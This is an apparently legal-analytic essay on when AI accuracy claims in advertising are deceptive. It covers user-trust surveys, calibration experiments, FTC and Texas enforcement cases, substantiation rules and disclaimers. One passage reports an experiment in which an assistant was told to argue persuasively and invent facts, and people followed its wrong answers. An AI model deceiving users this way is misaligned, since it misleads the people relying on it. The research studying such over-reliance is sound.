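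In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot. In the survey, 81% of respondents said they had received an answer they considered inaccurate in the previous 30 days: 6% very often, 13% quite often, 34% sometimes and 27% rarely. The other 19% said this had never happened. People can only report the errors they notice, so the true share who received a wrong answer is probably higher than 81%.

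On a five-point scale, respondents rated the accuracy of AI answers at 3.39 on average and their trustworthiness at 3.14. Their average response to "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" was 3.10, close to the midpoint. That average is of limited use under deception law, which protects a significant minority of reasonable consumers. It could mean that most respondents were neutral, or that a third assumed accuracy and a third firmly did not. The answers varied enough that a fair number of people must have agreed with the statement, and a court would want to know how many.

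### Where the 91% figure comes from

In July 2026 the FTC wrote that consumers accept AI outputs without fact-checking them more than 90% of the time, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) repeats the figure in its summary of the agency's proposal. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank that opposes the proposal, traces the figure to a Forbes article titled "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI". The article discussed a report by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, but the report counted conversations, not users.

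The 91% figure comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). Its researchers took 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between 20 and 26 January 2026. They kept only conversations with several exchanges and excluded greetings, tests and small talk. An AI model then marked 11 kinds of behaviour as present or absent in each conversation. One of them was checking "facts and claims that matter", which the model found in 8.7% of the conversations and did not find in the other 91%.

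The share of conversations that include fact-checking can differ greatly from the share of users who check facts. If every user has ten conversations and checks a fact in one of them, 90% of conversations contain no fact-checking, yet every user checks facts. Szóka and colleagues criticise the FTC for how it used the number, but they make the same mistake when they describe the 8.7% as a share of users.

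The method also misses most of the ways people check answers. Someone who opens another website, asks a colleague or runs the code leaves no trace in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledged this, and added that users may compare an answer with what they already know without typing anything. Many conversations may also contain little to check, for example when someone asks Claude to soften the tone of an email. The sample also covers only a single week, and its users were probably early adopters of Claude, which only 6% of American adults told Pew they use.

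Anthropic's later study, *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), gives an idea of how much checking a transcript can miss. An AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had registered for the company's courses, and 51% described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, tests or another person. These were keen and mostly experienced users who volunteered to talk about checking, so the 51% doesn't represent the public any better than the 91% does. In Warren and colleagues' more representative survey of 1,000 people, nearly 95% said they verify answers some of the time, 14 people said they always do, and 39 said they never do. People may exaggerate their own diligence, but they would have to be exaggerating enormously if nine in ten never check.

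Szóka and colleagues say the statistic "merely shows that users do not bother to double-check", perhaps because they are busy or lazy. The statistic does not show even that, since the users may have checked elsewhere. Their main objection is still sound, because a failure to check is not evidence that someone believes the answer is correct.

A little arithmetic shows why. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of checking. Take a user who thinks that one answer in ten is wrong and values the time needed to check at $1. If a bad recipe would waste $5 of ingredients, the expected loss from not checking is

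0.10 × $5 = $0.50

and it is sensible to start cooking. If a mistake about a lease would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $500, and the same user should check. Her belief about the chatbot's accuracy is identical in both cases. Conversely, a cautious person may expect 99 answers in 100 to be right and still have a lawyer read the lease. Relying on an answer therefore says little about how accurate the user expects it to be unless one also knows the stakes.

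Private plaintiffs in California must show that they relied on the seller's claim, which is different from relying on an AI answer. Craddock's decision to send out the confidentiality agreements ChatGPT drafted is evidence that she relied on the agreements. To show that OpenAI's marketing misled her, she would need other evidence, such as testimony that a particular statement persuaded her to subscribe.

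### Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

Experiments can measure belief more directly, because researchers know which answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers. In most cases the model also explained its answer. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional examinations, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

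Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers, and discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Someone who says "70%" about every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so she can't tell which answers to check.

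To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that was correct:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose participants give half the answers 90% confidence, but only 60% of those are right. They give the other half 50% confidence, and 50% of those are right. The calibration error would be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 percentage points.

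People who saw the models' ordinary explanations had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigned to its own answer. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. This finding best supports the view that users expect too much, but it is limited as evidence about the real world because the researchers deliberately chose questions across the whole range of model confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 answered 55% of them correctly, PaLM 2 50% and the GPT-4o model 63%. A participant used to easier questions could have had a reasonable idea of how ChatGPT usually performs and still overestimated its accuracy on these.

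The discrimination results are less open to this objection because they depend on how people ranked the answers, not on how many were wrong. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The people who read the explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

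In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the wording expressed uncertainty. The company that designs a chatbot therefore influences what users believe about the chatbot's accuracy with every answer, whatever the company's advertisements promised.

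The company cannot reliably pick out the wrong answers to mark as doubtful, because even a score of 0.75 means that a wrong answer gets more confidence than a right one about a quarter of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the general point that a model can estimate its average error rate well and still be poor at identifying which answers are wrong. A company that suppresses the doubtful answers will therefore lose many good ones as well.

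Users may also misunderstand a confidence percentage shown beside an answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about what such a percentage would mean. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, adding, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight interviews can't show how common each reading is, but they suggest that a company that advertises a percentage should find out what people take it to mean.

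#### When nobody tells the user what was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience with an assistant's errors. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions in separate conversations with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. After each conversation, the students gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct.

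In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student. Students whose assistant had been right every time adopted its answer in 95% of cases, compared with 80% for students with the mixed assistant. Students whose assistant had been wrong all four times still adopted its answer in 61% of cases, on a question they had been unsure about, while chance alone would have produced about 40%. These students had noticed the errors. When asked how often the assistant said incorrect things, they gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7.

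The second experiment was the same except that the students did not learn the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how persuasive it was. In their summary of the four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, people followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time.

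These percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users accept hallucinations, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to invent facts, and picked questions that students answered about as well as by guessing. The effect of feedback is more useful to a court. A programmer finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, but the café owner who asks about her lease may wait years to learn that an answer is wrong. Her long and apparently satisfactory experience with the chatbot is therefore weak evidence that she knows how reliable it is on leases.

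*Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people got better with practice at judging how reliable an AI's stated confidence was. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more did worse on questions it had answered wrongly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, a few relevant passages from it, or an AI explanation of whether the source supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and did about as well. The AI explanations also made them fast, but they relied on the explanations too much and made more mistakes.

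### How often the answers are wrong

The best-known figure for errors in use comes from an October 2025 study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Florida's attorney general cites this study against OpenAI.

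A significant problem was not always a false statement, because the journalists also assessed whether an answer gave proper sources, separated opinion from fact and supplied enough context. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025), by an analyst who promotes his own AI product, misreports the 45% as the rate of erroneous answers to queries in general. The 20% is a better estimate of factual error, and is bad enough for anyone who gets news this way. But it applies only to questions about the news, where facts change quickly, and to the versions of these products available in 2025.

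In a randomised study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now superseded, while a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

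Much of the difference arose in the conversation, where people left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several the model offered. A company that advertised "95% accurate on medical cases" based on the first result could cite a real test. But patients would reasonably take the number to describe how accurate the result is when a patient asks, and for that it would be far too high. Newer models may narrow the gap by asking better questions, but a company would have to test them with real users to find out.

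The evidence from 2026 is patchier. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that users still miss convincing errors, such as plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. It raised the possibility that people will stop checking answers once the tools are accurate enough, in which case a better model could leave users with as many errors as before. For example, if a chatbot got 10 answers in 100 wrong and users caught 6 of them, they would miss 4. If its successor got only 5 wrong but users caught just 1, they would still miss 4.

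A chatbot's performance on a particular subject can also get worse over time. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with known falsehoods. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, reported in May that Claude repeated false claims 15% of the time when they asked about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as a typical user might. It cited Russian state-affiliated media each time it repeated one. In seven earlier audits, from March 2025 to February 2026, Claude had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts. The 15% figure can't be applied to subjects like tax or cooking, because NewsGuard chose subjects on which false claims were already circulating. But the increase does show that a user's experience with a chatbot last year may not hold for the version she is using now.

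### The argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes

A company can respond, with good evidence, that no reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to be right every time. Four out of five regular users in Warren and colleagues' survey had noticed an inaccurate answer within a month, and nearly all of them check answers at least occasionally. Craddock's allegations may hurt her here. She alleges that she questioned ChatGPT about its truthfulness until 5 a.m., so she had evidently considered that it might not be truthful. She could reply that she asked because she didn't know, and that the answers reassured her.

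The 19% who had not noticed an inaccurate answer in the past month may still know that errors happen. Opponents may cite this figure because the FTC has found deception where smaller shares of consumers took a false meaning from an advertisement. But Warren and colleagues asked about experience in general, so the 19% doesn't show that any advertisement misled anyone.

The company's argument gets weaker as the claim becomes more specific. Buyers know that cars break down, but a manufacturer can still deceive them about how often. Similarly, a buyer who knows that chatbots err may not know whether a particular one errs on 2% of leases or on 20%. An advertisement with "98% accurate" printed over a picture of a lease gives her a figure, and nothing in her general knowledge contradicts it. She may even find the claim more persuasive because she knows that other chatbots make mistakes and thinks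 this company has solved the problem.

People seem to have some sense of which tasks are risky. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health and 77% about legal matters, compared with 59% for everyday questions. They also ran an experiment in which 5,151 adults each judged one example of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whether or not the chatbot displayed its confidence or its sources. However, people can know that a medical mistake would be serious without knowing how often chatbots make them. Reliability may not depend on the stakes at all, since a model can be excellent on common diseases and poor on a local pharmacy's opening hours.

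Knowing that AI answers can be wrong helps users least when they have to spot a particular error. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 95% of users were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI answers, whereas Steyvers' participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The two studies used different people and different questions, so they don't prove that users overrate their ability, but Anthropic's interviews make it plausible. The users interviewed most often named a lack of expertise in the subject as the obstacle to checking answers, and that is often why people ask a chatbot in the first place. A company that tells customers to check important answers is therefore asking many of them to do something they cannot do alone. Experiments have separately tested whether such a warning can still correct a misleading claim.

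Public officials have made claims about consumers' expectations that go beyond what anyone has measured. In a letter to the FTC, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia agreed with the agency that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and value accurate answers. They also denied that AI outputs are inherently neutral or reliable. Both positions are plausible, but the only evidence about consumers they cited was Pew's finding on how many people use chatbots daily.

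Most of this research also leaves out people who don't use chatbots, who make up half of American adults. Warren and colleagues studied only users, as did Anthropic. A television advertisement reaches both users and nonusers. If a company is trying to win new customers, a court should ask what nonusers would understand the advertisement to mean, because they haven't spent a month noticing a chatbot's mistakes.

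A copy test could supply much of the missing evidence if researchers asked the test and control groups how many answers out of 100 they expect to be right on the advertised task, and also had ordinary users try the product on that task. Suppose the group that saw the claim expects 95 right answers, the control group expects 80, and the product gives 82. The company could not blame the first group's error on popular ignorance about AI, because the control group was nearly right and the advertisement added 15 points. If both groups expected 95, the product would still fall 13 points short, but it would be much harder to show that the challenged claim was responsible.

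## The proof a company needs for an accuracy claim

A copy test shows what buyers take from an advertisement. American law also requires the seller to have evidence about the product itself before the advertisement runs. If the maker of the café owner's chatbot advertises it as "98% accurate" but has never tested it on leases, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive without finding out how accurate the chatbot is.

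### Why an untested claim can be deceptive

This substantiation rule goes back to the FTC's 1972 decision in its case against Pfizer. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law journal commentary on the decision, the FTC warned that a claim made without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if the product performs as advertised.

The FTC (1984) reasoned in a policy statement that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product also implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. If they have none, the implied claim is false, even if the claim about the product turns out to be true. The FTC considers the implied claim material because consumers would be less likely to rely on "98% accurate" if they knew the seller had guessed.

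Suppose the company did guess, and a test a year later shows that the chatbot is right about 98% of leases. The company has still broken the law. But the FTC said in 1984 that suing over a claim that has been proved true is often inappropriate, and that it might issue a narrower order if such evidence came out at trial. It will also consider later evidence that helps it evaluate the tests a company already had, but it won't let a company create entirely new support to make up for inadequate original support.

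The FTC usually alleges both that a claim was false and that the company lacked substantiation for it. To prove falsity, the FTC has to show how the product performs, but to prove lack of substantiation, it can concentrate on the evidence the company had. The second approach is particularly useful with AI, because a company may have replaced the advertised model long before anyone investigates, and outsiders may no longer be able to test the old one. Private plaintiffs in California generally can't rely on lack of substantiation.

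Sellers need evidence for implied claims as well as express ones. The FTC accepts that a company is unlikely to have evidence for a meaning it didn't think its advertisement conveyed, but expects companies to anticipate reasonable interpretations. Puffery needs no evidence because it makes no objective claim.

### How much evidence is enough

A company that mentions evidence in an advertisement, for example by writing "tests prove," must have at least that evidence. If the advertisement mentions no evidence, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis for the claim by considering the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

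A modest test by the company's own staff might be enough for a chatbot that suggests dinner recipes. A chatbot that checks whether two medicines are safe together needs much more evidence, because a false claim could injure someone. Few AI companies could plead that they couldn't afford any test, since running a model on a thousand questions is cheap compared with a clinical trial. Paying pharmacists to grade the answers costs more, and a trial with real patients costs more still. But a claim about what patients will get needs a trial with real patients, as the British study of medical scenarios suggests.

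The size of the test also matters. A chatbot that gets 49 of 50 test questions right scores 98%, but its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. If it gets 980 of 1,000 right, the plausible range narrows to roughly 97% to 99%. A larger test does not help, however, if its questions are unlike the ones customers ask.

The cases below show what the FTC and Texas have objected to and what companies have agreed to. None produced a ruling on how much evidence an AI accuracy claim needs.

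### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months. It offered to draft "ironclad" demand letters, write contracts and prepare cases for small claims court. Its website carried a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the service favourably with human lawyers. According to the FTC's complaint, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's site for young people.

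According to the complaint, when a subscriber wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked her for a short phrase about the incident. It responded to anything she added by thanking her and telling her how to edit her profile. It then generated a half-page letter containing her phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It said that employees had not checked the quality of the documents and advice most of these features generated, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The service used several technologies, including a connection to ChatGPT, but according to the FTC, none had been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of American law. The FTC alleged that the robot lawyer claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated.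 It also alleged that DoNotPay falsely claimed it could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations, given only an email address.

The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes a settlement that bars DoNotPay from claiming that an internet service works like a human lawyer or other professional unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it. The settlement also required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. No court or administrative judge ruled on the allegations.

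Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, supported the case but wrote separately to limit how broadly people interpreted it. In his view, the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as every other industry. He had no objection to a company that gives accurate legal advice by computer, or one that "honestly advertise[s] a system that provides something less". A company can therefore sell a mediocre contract generator if it doesn't describe it as a lawyer. The case also helps Craddock less than it first appears to, because DoNotPay named a profession and promised "perfectly valid legal documents", which is far more specific than calling ChatGPT an assistant.

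### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, offered a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. On its website, Workado advertised 98% accuracy (98.3% in some places) and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Limited use was free, and for about a year Workado sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research articles, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje (2023) reported that the model was 98.2% accurate on text of this kind and caught 99.7% of the machine-written summaries.

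A number very close to Workado's did come from a real test, but that test used academic writing. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text, and for text from several AI programs besides ChatGPT. The students had also published results for non-academic text. According to the FTC's complaint, their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC alleged that Workado relied on the academic result alone and did no testing of its own on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

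People often misreport the 53% figure. The FTC's own press release called it the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, but the complaint gives it as the share of AI-written texts that the model recognised. The difference is large. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% came from a single test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones:

2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

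The FTC compared the tool to a coin toss. That comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether the tool will notice her AI-written copy, but it doesn't fairly describe how the tool treats people who write their own, because a coin toss would clear only half of them. On either measure, Workado had no basis for advertising 98% accuracy.

This case also ended in a consent order, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), in the version proposed that April, bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order defines such evidence as tests or other evidence that qualified people have gathered objectively, by methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must have sufficiently recent evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats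 it. An AI company under such an order could not keep advertising last year's accuracy score after changing its model, unless it had reason to think the score still held.

Workado must also keep records of where its test data came from, how it avoided testing the model on its training data, and why the test suits the way customers use the product. The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement but did not require it to pay anything. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described one further duty, to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. This would have let customers see, before paying, what Workado had tested, but the text of the proposed order has no such provision, and the FTC did not list one when it announced the final order.

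### How one detector can have several accuracy figures

The FTC noted in the Workado case that a detector's mistake can lead to a false accusation of cheating. Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector. AI wrote 100 of them and students wrote 900. The detector catches 90 of the AI essays and wrongly flags 45 of the students' own. Its maker could report any of these figures:

| What the company measures | Calculation | Result |
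|---|---|---|
| Essays judged correctly | (90 + 855) ÷ 1,000 | 94.5% |
| AI essays caught | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Student essays cleared | 855 ÷ 900 | 95% |
| Accusations that are correct | 90 ÷ 135 | 66.7% |

A teacher whose student's essay has been flagged needs to know how often the detector's flags are wrong. The detector flagged 135 students, and 45 of them, a third, wrote their own essays. If she has read "94.5% accurate" on the website, she may well think her student is almost certainly guilty.

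The measured accuracy of an AI-essay detector depends on the mix of essays in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If the company tests it on 500 of each, it catches 450 AI essays and wrongly flags 25 human ones. Its accuracy is 92.5%, and about 5% of the essays it flags are human-written. In a school where AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, the same detector catches 18 and wrongly flags 49. Its accuracy rises to 94.9%, but 73% of the essays it flags are human-written. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in that school.

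The accuracy figure also depends on what the company counts as an error. The detector made 55 mistakes on the original 1,000 essays: 45 false accusations and 10 missed AI essays. Suppose the company adds an "unclear" category, and 100 essays fall into it, including 40 that the detector had got wrong. If the company leaves these 100 essays out of the calculation, 15 mistakes remain among 900 essays, and it can advertise 98.3% accuracy. The new category may improve the detector, because it spares some students an accusation, but customers should know that the detector gave no verdict on one essay in ten.

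The same choices arise with chatbots. Imagine that a chatbot gives 100 answers to legal questions, each 20 sentences long. Of the 2,000 sentences, 40 are false, spread over 30 answers. Then 98% of the sentences are correct, but only 70% of the answers are wholly correct. If the company counts only errors that a lawyer would call serious, and finds them in 5 answers, it can report 95% accuracy.

Each of these numbers is calculated correctly, but under deception law the company needs evidence for the meaning that reasonable customers take from its number. If teachers understand "94.5% accurate" as the chance that an accusation is right, the figure is misleading however carefully the company measured it. A company can avoid much of the problem by saying what it counted, for example "in our test, one in three flagged essays was written by a student". The four counts behind the table (90 caught,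 10 missed, 45 wrongly flagged and 855 cleared) make up a confusion matrix, and Workado has to keep any confusion matrix it produces when testing for a claim. The FTC can calculate every figure in the table from those four counts.

### Faces, weapons and sales calls

According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, between 2018 and 2024 IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as having "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" and "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces. It had submitted its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that independently tests such software and publishes the results. The algorithm was not among the 100 best, which contradicted IntelliVision's advertising.

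The FTC also alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and generated variants to get a larger number. "Zero bias" was an especially hard claim to support because any substantial difference between groups refutes it. Ferguson backed this count on the ground that the software's rates of missed and false matches both differed substantially between groups. The case ended in another settlement, with no ruling, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order forbids misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires competent and reliable testing to support such claims.

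Evolv makes security scanners for places such as schools and stadiums. The FTC sued it in federal court in Massachusetts in November 2024, alleging that it had advertised its AI as able to detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at a school, and a more sensitive setting led to a 50% false alarm rate. A more sensitive scanner catches more knives but also stops more students with laptops and water bottles. A company that claims its scanner both detects weapons and ignores harmless items should therefore have tested both at the same setting. Evolv settled without a ruling, agreeing not to make unsupported claims and to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

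In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that was supposed to handle sales and customer service calls in place of human staff. The complaint mainly alleges that Air AI misled small businesses about how much they could earn and about its refund guarantees, and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. A promise of earnings is an objective claim, so it needs substantiation just as an accuracy figure does. These allegations give little guidance on how accurate an AI product must be. They are more relevant to the FTC's ability to recover money, because the agency also accused Air AI of breaking its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities.

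### Pieces Technologies and the hallucination rate

The case closest to chatbots came from a state. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes so that doctors and nurses, in the company's words, "don't have to". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same rate.

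The Texas attorney general thought the figures were "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have violated the state's consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. At least four Texas hospitals had the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

It takes a great deal of evidence to support a rate this low. If severe hallucinations really occurred once in 100,000 outputs, the chance of seeing none in *n* outputs would be

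(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the rate it claimed. If it had found one, it would have needed to check about 474,000. The checkers would also have had to be extremely good, since a false sentence in a clinical note can look ordinary.

The rate also depends on what the company counts as an output and what it counts as severe, and a doctor can't tell either from the figure alone. If the company counts each sentence as an output and a typical note has 40 sentences, one severe hallucination in 100,000 outputs is one in every 2,500 notes. A busy hospital might produce that many notes in a few days.

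The settlement, announced in September 2024, addresses this problem by requiring Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written undertaking to the attorney general. Pieces paid nothing, and Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that it denied any violation. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The undertaking lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. Nobody has ruled on whether the rate was true, so the case mainly shows that a regulator will ask how a company arrived at such a number.

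### What the FTC can make a company do

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. If it had refused, the FTC would have found it hard to get the money. Since the Supreme Court ruled out refunds under Section 13(b) in *AMG Capital* (2021), the agency has relied on Section 19 of the FTC Act, which in most cases takes two steps, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026). The FTC first has to win a final order in its own administrative proceedings, then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC might well be able to show this if a company made up its accuracy figure, but it might not if the company sincerely relied on a poor test, even though the company had still broken the substantiation rule.

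In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, blocked the FTC from bringing deceptive advertising cases before its own administrative judge. The case concerned Intuit's advertisements for "free" TurboTax software. The FTC first sued in a California federal court, which refused a preliminary injunction. It then took the case to its administrative judge and won an order that restricted for 20 years how Intuit could advertise any product as free.

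Judge Edith Jones (2026) set the order aside in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*. She followed *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the federal securities regulator could not impose fines for fraud in its own proceedings. The Constitution reserves certain disputes for the courts, including the kinds that courts traditionally decided. Jones reasoned that deceptive advertising is such a dispute because, like the old actions for fraud and deceit, it centers on a false material representation. The FTC objected that, unlike a plaintiff in those actions, it does not have to prove intent or damage, but Jones considered these differences technical.

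Jones's reasoning applies less neatly to an unsubstantiated claim, since the claim about the product may be true. The FTC could argue that such cases fall outside the ruling, but its own theory weakens that argument, because it treats the claim as deceptive for implying evidence that the company doesn't have. Jones also described traditional fraud as covering statements that someone made without knowing whether they were true, which fairly describes a guessed accuracy figure.

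The Department of Justice (2026) told the Speaker of the House on 9 June that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the Intuit ruling, because the ruling largely followed *Jarkesy*, applied only to deceptive advertising and left the FTC free to sue in federal court. Five days earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld another agency's in-house penalties against a challenge based on the right to a jury trial (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). Other courts may cite that decision to support reading *Jarkesy* narrowly, but it does not directly undo the Intuit ruling, because Intuit had not claimed a right to a jury.

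Jones did not decide whether Intuit's advertisements were deceptive, or whether disclosures on its website could cure them. The FTC's opinion therefore remains a guide to how the agency reasons, but the accompanying order has no force. The ruling binds only courts in three states, but most national advertisers can bring their challenges in the Fifth Circuit, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business or ran the advertisement. Intuit did so even though it is based in California.

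The FTC can still ask a federal court to stop a misleading accuracy claim. It can also go directly to court to recover consumers' money when a company has broken one of the agency's specific rules, which is why the telemarketing and business opportunity charges against Air AI matter. No such rule covers accuracy claims for chatbots in general. Consent orders probably remain safe too, because Jones treated a party's consent as a reason earlier courts had allowed agencies to decide disputes. Breaking one can bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But a company has less reason to agree to a consent order if it knows the FTC would struggle to make it pay.

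In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. That case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not claims about its accuracy. The FTC had made the Workado order final only months earlier, under the same chairman.

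Many state statutes let attorneys general seek civil penalties and refunds, and neither *AMG Capital* nor the Intuit ruling limits what a state court can award. For a company with an untested accuracy figure, a state suit may now be a more expensive risk than an FTC case.

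## When a disclaimer corrects a misleading claim

A company that claims too high an accuracy figure can withdraw it, pay for a proper test, or keep it and add a warning. The warning costs almost nothing, and most chatbots already display one. In 2025 the line under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A warning can help the company under deception law only if it reaches the people who saw the claim and changes what they understood by it.

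### Clarifying a claim and contradicting it

In its guide for online advertisers, *.com Disclosures* (2013), the FTC wrote that a disclosure can qualify or limit a claim but cannot cure a false one. A shop that offers free delivery and adds "on orders over $30" beside the offer has limited its claim. If it offers free delivery on everything and adds in smaller print at the foot of the page that delivery costs $4, the note contradicts the offer. Many customers will see only the offer, and those who see both have no reason to believe the note instead.

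The leading court decision is *Removatron International Corp. v. FTC* (1989). Removatron sold salons a machine that sent radio-frequency energy through tweezers, and it advertised permanent hair removal. The federal appeals court in Boston held that a disclaimer protects an advertiser only if it is "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and leaves an accurate impression. The judges thought a weaker disclaimer would confuse people by giving the advertisement two contradictory meanings. They also held that each advertisement must be judged on its own, so an honest brochure does not excuse a misleading advertisement. In *FTC v. Direct Marketing Concepts* (2010), the same court applied this test to infomercials that promoted dietary supplements as treatments for cancer and other serious diseases, and held that the disclaimers did not protect the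 sellers.

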